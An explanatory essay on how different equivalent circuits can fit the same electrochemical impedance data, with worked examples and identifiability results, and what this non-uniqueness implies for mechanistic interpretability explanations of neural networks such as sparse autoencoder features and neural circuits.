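# Non-Unique Equivalent-Circuit Fits in Electrochemistry and What They Imply for Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

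## Impedance measurements, equivalent circuits and explanations of neural networks

Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy is a way to study batteries, fuel cells, corroding metals and biosensors without taking them apart. An experimenter applies a small alternating voltage at many frequencies and records the current at each one. Electrochemists usually interpret the results by drawing a small electrical circuit that would respond in the same way, then treating its resistors and capacitors as parts of the chemistry. They have long known that treating the components this way is risky, because quite different circuits can match the same measurements.

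Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field with a similar difficulty. Its researchers try to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks, above all the language models behind chat assistants, by what happens inside them. Some explanations identify internal quantities that stand for recognisable concepts, and others identify small groups of components that carry out a recognisable task. As with equivalent circuits, more than one explanation can pass the tests. How much interpretability researchers can learn from electrochemistry depends on the details of both fields.

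### What an impedance measurement records

For a steady current, the resistance of a device is the voltage across it divided by the current through it. Impedance extends this ratio to alternating signals. If the voltage is a small sine wave, the current is a sine wave of the same frequency, but it may lead or lag the voltage, and the ratio of their amplitudes doesn't capture this shift. Engineers therefore write each wave as a complex number whose length gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase, or position in the cycle. The impedance Z is the complex voltage divided by the complex current, as a function of frequency.

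Harrington (2004), in *Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy*, a set of course notes, describes the usual procedure. A generator adds a sine wave of about 5 millivolts to the steady voltage on the cell. An analyser measures the amplitude and phase of the alternating voltage and current, computes the impedance Z, and moves on to the next frequency. The signal has to be small because electrochemical cells do not obey Ohm's law, so doubling the voltage need not double the current, but the curve of current against voltage is nearly straight over a few millivolts. Mittal, Shanbhag and Joshi (2026), in *When Spectroscopies Speak the Same Language*, put the practical lower limit on frequency at about a thousandth of a cycle per second. One cycle then lasts about 17 minutes, during which the cell must not drift.

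Impedance is measured over a range of frequencies because the processes in a cell run at different speeds. When the voltage alternates slowly, all of them follow it. As the frequency rises, the slower ones respond less and eventually stop responding, and the frequencies at which this happens give information about their rates.

In one of Harrington's exercises, a 5-millivolt signal at 1,000 hertz drives a current of 0.69 milliamperes, which runs 74.4 degrees ahead of the voltage. The length of Z is 5/0.69, or 7.2 ohms, with a component of 1.9 ohms in step with the current and another of 7.0 ohms a quarter-cycle out of step. No reaction occurs at this voltage, so the natural interpretation is a 1.9-ohm resistor in series with a 23-microfarad capacitor. But a 27-ohm resistor in parallel with a 21-microfarad capacitor would have the same impedance at 1,000 hertz. Telling the two circuits apart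 requires a measurement at a second frequency, which works because their impedances change with frequency in different ways.

### One resistor and one capacitor

A resistor turns electrical energy into heat, and its impedance is its resistance R at every frequency. A capacitor stores charge on two facing plates. The current into it equals its capacitance C times the rate at which the voltage changes, so a rapidly alternating voltage produces a large current and a steady voltage produces none. When the voltage is written as a complex wave, its rate of change is the voltage multiplied by s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω, the angular frequency, is 2π times the number of cycles per second. The impedance of a capacitor is therefore 1/(sC).

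Impedances in series add. In parallel, their reciprocals add. A resistor and a capacitor side by side thus have

1/Z = 1/R + sC, and so Z = R/(1 + sRC).

The product RC, usually written τ, is the pair's time constant, in seconds. As the pair relaxes after the outside current stops, its voltage falls to about 37 percent of its starting value in one time constant.

Electrochemists like to plot each measured impedance as a point, with the real part x running to the right and the imaginary part, with its sign reversed, running up as y. For the resistor-capacitor pair, the formula splits into

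x = R/(1 + ω²τ²) and y = Rωτ/(1 + ω²τ²).

Adding the squares of x and y gives x² + y² = R²/(1 + ω²τ²), which equals Rx. This rearranges to (x − R/2)² + y² = (R/2)², the equation of a circle with radius R/2 centred at (R/2, 0). Since y is never negative, only the upper half appears.

A 100-ohm resistor in parallel with a 20-microfarad capacitor has a time constant of 2 milliseconds. At 8 hertz the point is near the right end of the semicircle, at x = 99 and y = 9.9. It reaches the top, at x = 50 and y = 50, when ω = 1/τ, or about 80 hertz. At 800 hertz it is near the origin, at x = 1 and y = 9.9. Doubling the capacitance would leave the semicircle unchanged but halve the frequency at each point, so the shape alone determines R but does not determine C.

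When a plot shows several overlapping semicircles, electrochemists attribute them to distinct relaxation processes, as Mittal and colleagues note. This interpretation already assumes a model. Usler, Fertig and Janssen (2026) point out in *The impedance of a charged flat-plate electric double-layer capacitor* that reading a semicircle's diameter as a resistance tacitly assumes a resistor and a capacitor in parallel. Similarly, splitting a spectrum into a sum of parts assumes that the parts are electrically in series. They prefer to write the assumption down as a circuit, where a mistake is easier to spot.

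### Equivalent circuits and their usual meaning

An equivalent circuit is a network of idealised electrical elements whose impedance matches that of a cell. The simplest useful circuit for an electrode in a liquid has three elements, and Harrington derives it by following the movement of charge.

Charge that arrives through the wire can stay on the metal, where it attracts ions of the opposite sign to the liquid side of the boundary. The two facing layers of charge act as a capacitor, with the double-layer capacitance Cdl. Charge can also cross the boundary by taking part in a chemical reaction. For a small change in voltage, the reaction current changes in proportion, whatever the frequency, so a simple reaction acts as a resistor. This is the charge-transfer resistance Rct. The same voltage drives both processes, which puts the two elements in parallel. Ions then carry the whole current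 through the liquid, and the opposition they meet is the solution resistance Rs, in series with the rest:

Z = Rs + Rct/(1 + sRctCdl).

On the plot this is a semicircle of diameter Rct, shifted to the right by Rs.

People who use the method rely on these numbers to judge how fast a reaction is, because a fast reaction has a small charge-transfer resistance (Rct). For a one-electron reaction at equilibrium and room temperature, Rct is about 26 millivolts divided by the current density that the forward and backward reactions each carry. Many biosensors use Rct as their reading. Lazanas and Prieto Simón (2025) explain in *A Guide to Recognizing Your Electrochemical Impedance Spectra* that molecules which bind to the electrode's coating hinder the passage of electrons, so the resistance rises with the number of bound molecules. The double-layer capacitance can at least be checked roughly against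 typical values. The primer *Basics of Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy* gives 20 to 60 microfarads per square centimetre for bare metal, and the 23 microfarads in Harrington's exercise, on an electrode of 0.8 square centimetres, fall within that range at 28.5 microfarads per square centimetre.

*Mechanism and equivalent circuits in electrochemical impedance spectroscopy* (Harrington and van den Driessche, 2011) uses the three-element circuit to show what a good match between elements and physical processes looks like, and then shows how quickly the match breaks down. When the reacting molecules run short near the electrode and diffusion has to bring more, the standard remedy is the Randles circuit, which adds an element for diffusion (the Warburg element) in series with the charge-transfer resistance. But this element's parameter depends on the reaction as well as on diffusion. Harrington's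 notes list as a misconception the belief that each resistor corresponds to a reaction step. Similarly, an inductor is included in a circuit because the current has the phase that an inductor would give it. A real inductor stores energy in a magnetic field, but including one in the circuit does not imply that the cell stores any magnetic energy.

In practice the circuit comes before the numbers. *Robust interpretation of electrochemical impedance spectra using numerical complex analysis* (2025) describes the standard approach: the analyst starts from a hypothetical circuit, chosen by experience or intuition, and fits it to the data. The fitting is usually by least squares. A computer varies the element values P to make the following sum as small as it can:

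S(P) = Σ ( [xₖ − x(ωₖ, P)]² + [yₖ − y(ωₖ, P)]² ) / |Zₖ|²

The sum runs over the measured frequencies ωₖ. The measured point is (xₖ, yₖ), and x(ωₖ, P) and y(ωₖ, P) are the coordinates the circuit would give. Impedances in one spectrum often span a factor of a thousand or more, so each term is divided by the squared size of the measured impedance to keep the largest values from dominating the sum. The program starts from guessed values, adjusts them step by step to lower S, and stops when further steps no longer lower it. The analyst may then have to try again from another guess.

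The division by |Zₖ|² is one choice among several, and the choice can change the result considerably. Jaberi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of different loss functions for fitting equivalent circuit models*, tried six versions of the sum on 9,000 artificial spectra. With the version above, 98.7 percent of the fits met their quality threshold, compared with 37 percent when the division was left out. One unweighted fit had an R², a common measure of agreement, of 0.999 out of 1, yet its weighted sum was about 30, where the threshold was 0.01. They also cite an older result by J. R. Macdonald, who fitted a circuit with two time constants to data from hydrogen-doped lithium nitride. With the same data and circuit, his estimate of one resistance ranged from 559 to 1,122 ohms, depending only on the version of the sum.

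Usler and colleagues defend equivalent circuits as a practical tool, but they hold that quantitative agreement alone does not give reliable physical insight.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns the numbers at each token into new ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Anyone who has the model can read all of them for any input, but this doesn't tell them what the activations mean. An electrochemist can't measure the internal state of a cell so completely.

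A neuron, which is a single number in a network's activation, often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes what it would look like if each neuron stood for one concept, as one might hope. A neuron for "blue" would be large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising it artificially would push the output towards blue things. Because real neurons often don't work this way, researchers have turned from single neurons to directions. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, that is, a fixed pattern across many neurons. The space has room for far more than d directions if they need only be nearly perpendicular.

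A sparse autoencoder is a model that researchers train to find such directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few. A feature is one direction in the dictionary, usually with a human-readable label. (Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any structure in the activations that tracks a concept and affects its expression.) Given an activation h, the first half of the autoencoder computes a list z of strengths, most of them zero. The second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation ĥ. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

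‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is a squared error, much like the one used to fit a circuit. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild the activation perfectly, and so do five units of the third. The error is zero either way, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the total of the two terms is lower for the description with a single feature.

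Real dictionaries are often four to eight times as wide as the activation. Barez and colleagues report that versions with a fixed number of active features commonly allow between 32 and 150 at a time. A person or another language model labels the features afterwards by examining the passages where each is strongest and identifying what they have in common. A feature that is active on "blue", "navy" and "azure" might get the label "the colour blue".

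A stronger claim needs an intervention. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding or removing a single direction can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request. The direction is plainly involved in refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only or the complete representation of refusal in the model.

### Neural circuits and how researchers test them

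Features describe what a network represents. To explain how it does something, researchers look for a neural circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they say produces a given behaviour. The components may be features or parts of the architecture such as attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another.

A well-known small example is the pair of attention heads that perform induction, which means continuing a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Zelda Okafor" and, a page later, "Zelda" again, where each name is one token. The first head marks every position with the preceding token, so the position of "Okafor" is marked "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", the other head gives most of its weight to the position with the matching mark and copies the token there, which raises the probability of "Okafor" as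 the next word.

Researchers test such an explanation by intervening on the network while it runs. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero or with its average. If the account of induction is right, ablating the second head should make "Okafor" less likely. In patching, they replace the activation with the value it takes on another input. They could run the network on a version of the story about "Zelda Marsh", save the second head's output, and insert it into the run about Okafor. The prediction should then move towards "Marsh". Patching is more informative here because it shows which name the head passes on, not only that the head matters.

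A neural circuit as a whole has to do more than contain parts that matter. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour when it runs without the rest of the network, which in practice means with everything outside it ablated. One common score is

(circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where each term is some measure of the behaviour, such as the margin by which the right name beats a wrong one, and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. If the full network has a margin of 4.0, the empty one 0.5 and the neural circuit 3.65, the faithfulness is 0.9. In the line of work that looks for the smallest sufficient set of components, Barez and colleagues explain, researchers count a neural circuit as a success if it recovers the network's performance on a set of examples that exercise the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders face a similar test: researchers put the approximation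 ĥ in place of the real activation and measure how much worse the network then predicts text.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

The word "circuit" can mislead here because it means different things in the two fields. An equivalent circuit is a model fitted to voltage and current measured from outside the cell, and its resistors are not physical parts of the cell. A neural circuit is a subset of the network's actual components, which researchers can switch off one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is more like an equivalent circuit in this respect, because its dictionary is not part of the network. Researchers fit the dictionary to the network's activations after deciding how many directions it should hold and how heavily to penalise their use. The fit alone does not show whether the network itself uses those directions.

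The fields do share a way of accepting explanations. An equivalent circuit passes if its impedance matches the measured impedance to within the noise. A dictionary passes if it rebuilds the activations from a few features at a time, and a neural circuit passes if it is faithful. Yet different equivalent circuits can have exactly the same impedance, and researchers have found several neural circuits for one behaviour. If several explanations pass these tests, what would make one of them correct?

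## Different equivalent circuits with the same impedance

Electrochemists can answer part of this question with algebra. The impedance of any network of resistors and capacitors can be written as a formula, and two networks with the same formula fit any impedance data equally well. Inferring a circuit from its measured impedance can go wrong in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

The analyst may not know how the elements are arranged. Two structures (circuit diagrams without values) are indistinguishable if, with suitable values, they can produce exactly the same impedance at every frequency. Even when the arrangement is known, several sets of values may produce the same impedance. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect data, free of noise and available at every frequency, would determine a single set of values. Real data are noisy and cover a limited range of frequencies, so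 they may leave the values too uncertain to use even when perfect data would determine them. A model is practically identifiable if the data an experimenter can actually get determine its values to a useful precision.

A circuit can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, the data may uniquely determine the values of its elements even though it is the wrong circuit.

### Three circuits with one impedance

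Suppose a cell has the same impedance as two resistor-capacitor pairs in series, one of 100 ohms and 10 microfarads, the other of 100 ohms and 30 microfarads. The time constants are 1 and 3 milliseconds. This arrangement is the series form, or Voigt circuit, and its impedance is the sum of two terms:

Z = 100/(1 + 0.001s) + 100/(1 + 0.003s) = 200(1 + 0.002s) / [(1 + 0.001s)(1 + 0.003s)].

The last expression comes apart in other ways too. At very high frequencies only the highest powers of s matter, and 1/Z approaches 0.000003s²/(0.4s), or 0.0000075s. That is 1/Z for a capacitor of 7.5 microfarads, so put such a capacitor directly across the terminals. The rest of the circuit then has to supply

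1/Z − 0.0000075s = (1 + 0.0025s) / [200(1 + 0.002s)].

The reciprocal of this is the impedance 200(1 + 0.002s)/(1 + 0.0025s), which approaches 160 ohms at high frequencies. Subtracting a 160-ohm resistor leaves 40/(1 + 0.0025s), the impedance of a 40-ohm resistor in parallel with a 62.5-microfarad capacitor. The result is the ladder form, in which a 7.5-microfarad capacitor is in parallel with a branch containing the 160-ohm resistor in series with that resistor-capacitor pair.

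The parallel form, or Maxwell circuit, starts from the same 7.5-microfarad capacitor. At zero frequency the remainder in the equation above equals 1/200, which is 1/Z for a 200-ohm resistor. Subtracting 1/200 from the remainder leaves 0.0000025s/(1 + 0.002s), which is 1/Z for an 800-ohm resistor in series with a 2.5-microfarad capacitor. The parallel form therefore has the 7.5-microfarad capacitor, the 200-ohm resistor and this series branch connected in parallel.

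The three circuits have exactly the same impedance at every frequency. At an angular frequency of 500 radians per second (about 80 hertz), for example, each has an impedance of 110.8 ohms in phase with the current and 86.2 ohms a quarter-cycle out of phase.

This ambiguity becomes a problem when someone interprets the circuit elements. Harrington complains that data analysis very often consists of fitting a circuit and then guessing what its elements represent. An analyst who wants the charge-transfer resistance would probably take it from the faster pair in the series form, from the resistor next to the outer capacitor in the ladder form, and from the resistor directly across the terminals in the parallel form.

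| | Series form | Ladder form | Parallel form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors (ohms) | 100, 100 | 160, 40 | 200, 800 |
| Capacitors (microfarads) | 10, 30 | 7.5, 62.5 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Resistance read as "charge transfer" (ohms) | 100 | 160 | 200 |

For a one-electron reaction at equilibrium on an electrode of one square centimetre, dividing 26 millivolts by the resistance in each reading gives current densities of 0.26, 0.16 and 0.13 milliamperes per square centimetre. Identical data therefore give reaction rates that differ by up to a factor of two, depending on the reading.

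An application note from the instrument maker BioLogic, *ZFit and equivalent electrical circuits (EIS Equivalent Circuit) Battery*, repeats the exercise with a real measurement, taken from 1 hertz to 100 kilohertz. The measured object was a test box, made mainly of two transistors, that imitates a metal growing a protective film. The three forms and a fourth circuit fitted the spectrum practically equally well, though none of them contains a transistor. Converting the fitted ladder values to the parallel form predicted 192.0 ohms for one resistor, and fitting the parallel form directly gave 191.9 ohms. But the resistor that an analyst would read as charge transfer is about 118 ohms in the ladder form and 307.5 ohms in the parallel form.

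### What the circuits have in common

The three circuits have the same total resistance but differ in every individual resistance. The most important quantities they share are the poles and the zero of the impedance. The poles are the values of s at which Z becomes infinite, here −1,000 and −333 per second, and the zero is the value at which Z vanishes, here −500 per second. A steady alternating signal has an imaginary s = jω, so it never takes these real values, but the measured curve still determines them.

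The poles and zero also have a physical meaning. If the outside current stops, the terminal voltage decays as a sum of two exponentials, with time constants of 1 and 3 milliseconds, whichever circuit is behind the terminals. If the voltage is instead held at a new value, the current settles with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, which corresponds to the zero. The 1 and 3 millisecond time constants belong to individual resistor-capacitor pairs only in the series form. The ladder form's one resistor-capacitor pair has a time constant of 2.5 milliseconds, which matches neither.

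All three circuits behave as a resistance of 200 ohms at very low frequencies and as a capacitance of 7.5 microfarads at very high frequencies. In the series form, this capacitance comes from combining the two capacitors in series (1/10 + 1/30 = 1/7.5). The total resistance, the two poles and the zero determine the whole curve, including the high-frequency capacitance. The data thus supply four numbers, and each circuit has two resistors and two capacitors with which to reproduce them. *Robust interpretation of electrochemical impedance spectra using numerical complex analysis* concludes that the poles and zeros characterise the data uniquely, but the fitted circuits may not be unique.

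Anyone with the values for one form can calculate the values for the others, so it is debatable whether the forms are competing accounts of the cell or one account written in different ways.

### Larger families

BioLogic's note cites work on such families from as early as 1972. In 1994 S. Fletcher published *Tables of Degenerate Electrical Networks*, a reference for analysts who fit equivalent circuits, in which "degenerate" means having the same impedance. According to BioLogic's *ZSim and ZFit as learning tools. Part VI*, Fletcher showed that, for two resistors and two capacitors, the series, ladder and parallel forms belong to a set of four. The fourth is a second kind of ladder. In the worked example, it would be a 200-ohm resistor in parallel with a branch containing a 10-microfarad capacitor in series with a parallel pair, a 50-ohm resistor and a 30-microfarad capacitor.

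The families carry over to larger circuits. Harrington and van den Driessche take a spectrum with three semicircles and draw three circuits for it, each with three resistors and three capacitors: a chain of three pairs, a longer ladder, and a set of branches side by side. All three reduce to a single fraction with three poles and two zeros, which alternate along the negative axis, as the poles and the zero do in the smaller example. There is also a quick test for further members of the family. Any other arrangement of three resistors and three capacitors is equivalent if it still conducts when someone removes the capacitors, and if it has no resistance left when plain wires replace them. (Elements that merge, such as two resistors in series, count as one.)

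In their example, a molecule attaches to a metal surface, rearranges there and leaves, and the equations for the reaction rates lead to this form of impedance. But other reaction mechanisms with the same number of independent steps lead to the same circuits, so an analyst who knew which circuit to draw would still have several mechanisms to choose from.

Of the three circuits, Harrington and van den Driessche recommend the ladder, because its elements convert easily into the rate constants of the reaction, while in the chain of pairs the double-layer capacitance is mixed into every element. They also say it is better to fit the form one wants to use than to convert from another, because with real data the errors grow in the conversion, although with ideal data the choice would not matter. These reasons concern convenience and accuracy, and they are not evidence that the cell is built like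 a ladder.

The number of candidates also rises with the number of elements. *Robust interpretation* lists all 440 circuits that can be built by connecting up to five resistors and capacitors in series and parallel. The test spectrum came from one of them, a circuit with three resistors and two capacitors, at 101 frequencies between 1 hertz and 1 megahertz. An algorithm recovered two poles and two zeros from the data. Only 48 of the 440 circuits have that many, and only ten of those have no pole or zero at zero frequency, as the data required. All ten can reproduce the spectrum exactly, so the spectrum cannot identify which of them generated it.

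Mittal and colleagues add that researchers use similar networks to study soft materials and insulators, but that the choice of circuit matters more in electrochemistry because electrochemists identify each element with a distinct process.

### Unique values within one circuit

*Identifiability of generalised Randles circuit models* (Alavi, Mahdi and colleagues, 2015) defines three grades of structural identifiability for a circuit whose structure is known but whose component values are not. The model is globally identifiable if no other set of values produces the same impedance at practically every frequency, locally identifiable if finitely many other sets do, and unidentifiable if infinitely many do.

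A circuit with two resistors in series and a capacitor across both is unidentifiable because only the sum of the resistances affects the impedance. Resistances of 30 and 70 ohms give the same impedance as 50 and 50. The series form is locally identifiable because its impedance is a sum of two terms, and exchanging the pairs only reorders the terms. The ladder form is globally identifiable because its two resistors occupy different positions, so exchanging their values changes the impedance.

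BioLogic's *ZSim and ZFit as learning tools. Part VII* shows the effect of the exchange on a fit to test data from a series form with pairs of 150 ohms and 60 microfarads, and 325 ohms and 1,000 microfarads. Depending on the starting values, the program assigned the first pair's values to either position, with the same error each time. BioLogic calls this circuit unidentifiable, whereas Alavi and colleagues would call it locally identifiable, but the difference is only in terminology.

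Alavi and colleagues prove the general case for a common battery model, a chain of n resistor-capacitor pairs in series with a resistor and a capacitor. With one pair, the circuit is globally identifiable. With more, there are n! solutions (n factorial, the number of ways to order n things), so two pairs have 2 solutions and five have 120. The impedance determines its poles, which are the roots of its denominator, but not which pole belongs to which pair. Assigning the poles to the pairs determines each pair's capacitance and then its resistance. The solutions therefore differ only in the order of the pairs, and a rule such as "list the fastest pair first" leaves exactly one.

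The proof assumes that all the time constants differ. If two pairs had the same time constant τ, their impedances would sum to (R₁ + R₂)/(1 + sτ), so we could recover only the total resistance and could not distinguish the two processes from a single one.

Bortner and Sullivant (2021), in *Structural Identifiability of Series-Parallel LCR Systems*, prove a rule for circuits built by series and parallel connections from only two kinds of element, such as resistors and capacitors. The impedance of such a circuit can be written as a ratio of two polynomials, scaled so that one coefficient equals 1. The circuit is locally identifiable exactly when the number of remaining coefficients equals the number of elements. In the worked example, the impedance is (200 + 0.4s)/(1 + 0.004s + 0.000003s²), which has four coefficients besides the 1. Each form of the circuit has four elements, so each is locally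 identifiable. Two resistors in series, with a capacitor in parallel across both, are not locally identifiable because they have three elements but only two coefficients. Some circuits that combine resistors, capacitors and inductors have more coefficients than elements, and Bortner and Sullivant leave the general rule for these three-element-type circuits open.

BioLogic prefers the ladder form to the series form because the ladder fit does not depend on the starting values. That is a sensible practical reason. However, because the ladder is globally identifiable, fitting it gives one definite answer even when the data come from two pairs in series. In the worked example, this answer is 160 ohms from every starting point. The repeatability shows that no other values would work for a ladder, but it does not confirm that the circuit is a ladder.

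### Constant phase elements

The examples so far use ideal capacitors, and real electrodes rarely behave so simply. Where a surface is rough, porous or uneven, the semicircle on the plot usually looks flattened. Electrochemists then replace the capacitor with a constant phase element, whose impedance is

Z = 1/(Q s^α),

where Q plays the part of the capacitance and the exponent α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the element is a capacitor, with α = 0 it is a resistor, and with α = ½ it is the Warburg element for diffusion. The name comes from its phase. With α = 0.8, for instance, the voltage lags the current by 72 degrees at every frequency, compared with 90 degrees for a capacitor.

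This element introduces a fractional power of s, which no finite number of poles and zeros can reproduce, and adds a parameter to each pair. Even so, Alavi, Mahdi and colleagues (2015) show in *Structural Identifiability Analysis of Fractional Order Models with Applications in Battery Systems* that a series resistor followed by one such pair is globally identifiable, and that a longer chain with finitely many pairs has finitely many solutions.

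Constant phase elements, though less ideal than capacitors, can make circuit structures easier to tell apart. In *Distinguishability of equivalent circuits containing CPEs*, Berthier, Diard and Michel (2001) studied the four circuits with two resistors when constant phase elements replace both capacitors. If the two exponents are equal, the circuits remain indistinguishable, and they give the 12 formulas that convert each circuit into the other three. The circuits become distinguishable, at least in theory, if the exponents differ.

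The reason is visible in the numerators. For the series form and the ladder form, written as single fractions, these are

series: R₁ + R₂ + R₁R₂(Q₁s^α + Q₂s^β)

ladder: R₁ + R₂ + R₁R₂Q₂s^β.

When α and β are equal, both numerators have a constant and one power of s, just as they do for capacitors, so suitable values make the two fractions match. When the exponents differ, the series form has two powers of s in its numerator and the ladder form has only one, so no choice of values can remove the extra power.

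The ladder and parallel forms are an exception to this rule. Both have an element directly across the terminals, and they differ only in what is connected in parallel with it. In the worked example, that is 160 ohms in series with the 40-ohm pair for the ladder, and 200 ohms in parallel with the 800-ohm branch for the parallel form. Each of these parts contains a single capacitor, and the algebra that makes them equal still holds when s is replaced by s^β. Constant phase elements with two different exponents therefore distinguish the series form from the other two, but the "charge transfer" resistance can still be read as 160 or 200 ohms for the same impedance.

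### Noise and a limited range of frequencies

A theoretical difference between circuits can be detected only if it is larger than the errors in the data. In *Distinguishability of Battery Equivalent-Circuit Models Containing CPEs*, Poihipi, Scott and Dunn describe how Berthier's group tested the four circuits on artificial spectra. The fits distinguished the circuits when the spectra had no noise, but not once the noise exceeded 1 percent.

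Noise also makes it hard to determine the values within a single circuit. Suppose an analyst knows that the cell in the worked example has the series form. A circuit with 120 ohms and 9.1 microfarads in one pair, and 80 ohms and 42 microfarads in the other, has an impedance within about 2 percent of the true one at every frequency, although its resistances are 20 percent off and its second capacitance is 40 percent off. The errors in the resistances and in the time constants largely cancel. Measuring at many frequencies helps to average out random noise, but it does not remove a 2 percent instrument error that varies smoothly with frequency. By the theorem, this circuit is locally identifiable, and it is unique once the pairs are ordered, but its practical identifiability is still poor.

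Simulations show the same gap between theory and practice. Alavi and colleagues generated data from a battery model with two pairs, whose structure they had just proved identifiable, and fitted the model 100 times from random starting values. Even without noise, the estimates of the first pair's resistance scattered by about 20 percent of their mean. When the signal was ten times as large as the noise, this scatter rose to about 25 percent, and the scatter for the capacitor at the end of the chain rose from 17 to 29 percent. These figures exclude about ten runs in each set that ended in implausible values. Li, Lyu and Han (2022), in *Robust and fast estimation of equivalent circuit model*, report errors of 1 to 26 percent in fitted resistances, depending on the noise and other factors.

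The frequency range matters at least as much. If the measurement in the worked example stopped at 8 hertz, a single resistor-capacitor pair of 200 ohms and 10 microfarads would match it to within 0.3 percent, with no sign of a second pair. If it covered only frequencies above 16 kilohertz, a single 7.5-microfarad capacitor would match it to within 1 percent. Nearly all the information that distinguishes two processes from one lies between those two frequencies.

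The informative frequency range can be hard to reach for batteries. Poihipi and colleagues built an artificial battery spectrum in which a series resistor dominates between a thousandth of a hertz and 1 hertz, and the other elements show up mainly at lower frequencies. Measurements that stop at the usual practical limit of a thousandth of a hertz would reveal little besides the resistor. They measured two lithium-ion cells down to half a millionth of a hertz, where one cycle takes 23 days.

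*Robust interpretation* gives an example from a real cell in which the remaining uncertainty affects the result. The cell contained two identical porous battery electrodes, and the aim was to find the resistance to ions moving through the pores. Two different minimal circuits gave the same impedance formula. With that formula, any pore resistance between about 80 and 110 ohms fit the measurements well, and the curves differed most between 1 and 100 hertz. Battery researchers use this resistance to calculate how winding the pores are. The calculated value is proportional to the resistance, so it has the same relative uncertainty.

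### Why extra elements always improve a fit

Adding an element to a circuit can never make its best fit worse, because the larger circuit can always reproduce the smaller one, for example by setting an added series resistor to zero ohms. With noisy data the fit nearly always improves a little, because the extra element lets the curve follow some of the random errors. A better fit therefore doesn't by itself show that the larger circuit is the better one. A spectrum at 60 frequencies contains 120 numbers. If the correct circuit has four elements, the squared errors of its fit add up to about 116 times the variance of the noise, and each unnecessary element lowers that total by roughly one more variance.

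Poihipi and colleagues tried to work out when adding an element to a circuit is justified. They generated data from a circuit with eight parameters and fitted six circuits to the data, built up step by step from three parameters to eight. Without noise, only the true circuit brought the error to zero. They then added 1 percent noise, in 30 random versions. The three smallest circuits still fitted visibly worse, but the errors of the circuits with six, seven and eight parameters overlapped. The result was the same at 3 percent noise, and they expect that about half a percent would be enough to make the errors of the three largest circuits overlap.

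Poihipi and colleagues advise taking the simplest circuit that does as well as the others, which here has six parameters. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a battery will respond, but the circuit is wrong as a description of what generated the data, since the true circuit had two more parameters. They accept that the data may fail to justify a more complicated model "even if that model might be more correct". For their two real cells, the same procedure chose a circuit with five parameters for the first and six for the second. The second cell's data were noisier, with almost three times the error, but covered a wider range of frequencies. The number of elements the procedure finds therefore depends on the measurement as well as on the battery.

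Preferring simple circuits can guard against fitting noise, but it can't help choose between the series, ladder and parallel forms, because they have the same number of elements and the same error on any data set, however good. Autolab's *Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy (EIS) Part 5*, another instrument maker's guide, advises relying in such cases on prior knowledge or complementary experiments, such as changing one part of the cell and checking which elements change with it.

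## Several neural circuits for one behaviour

Electrochemists can compare the formulas of two equivalent circuits to prove that the circuits are indistinguishable. This is rarely possible for neural networks, but a computer can check every candidate explanation of a very small one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this to count the explanations that pass the usual tests.

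The term "identifiability" comes from statistics. A behaviour's explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. An explanation here consists of an algorithm and a placement, which assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's intermediate values. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or its placement. An account of single neurons and an account of whole layers would not count as incompatible, because both could be true.

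This is a broader notion than structural identifiability, because the structure of the explanation is in doubt here too.

### Two ways to search for an explanation

Researchers can first find a neural circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues judge the circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. To interpret a circuit, they decide for each neuron which activations stand for 0 and which for 1, and look for a logic gate that fits. The interpretation is consistent if running the network and then translating its activations into 0s and 1s gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gates.

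Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They use patching to test whether particular neurons hold the algorithm's intermediate values. Suppose the algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and answers 1 if the first statement is true and the second false. On the inputs (0, 0) its answer is 0. If we replace only the value of "at least one input is 1" with its value on (1, 0), the answer becomes 1. If a neuron holds this value, then giving it its activation from (1, 0) while the network runs on (0, 0) should also change the network's output to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

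### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections, so there are about 262,000 ways to keep some and drop the rest, few enough to try them all.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found 85 neural circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. This is an undercount, because the search matched each logic gate to a single neuron and never to a group. The paper also worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. It tried only two algorithms, and both fit, with 159 perfect placements between them.

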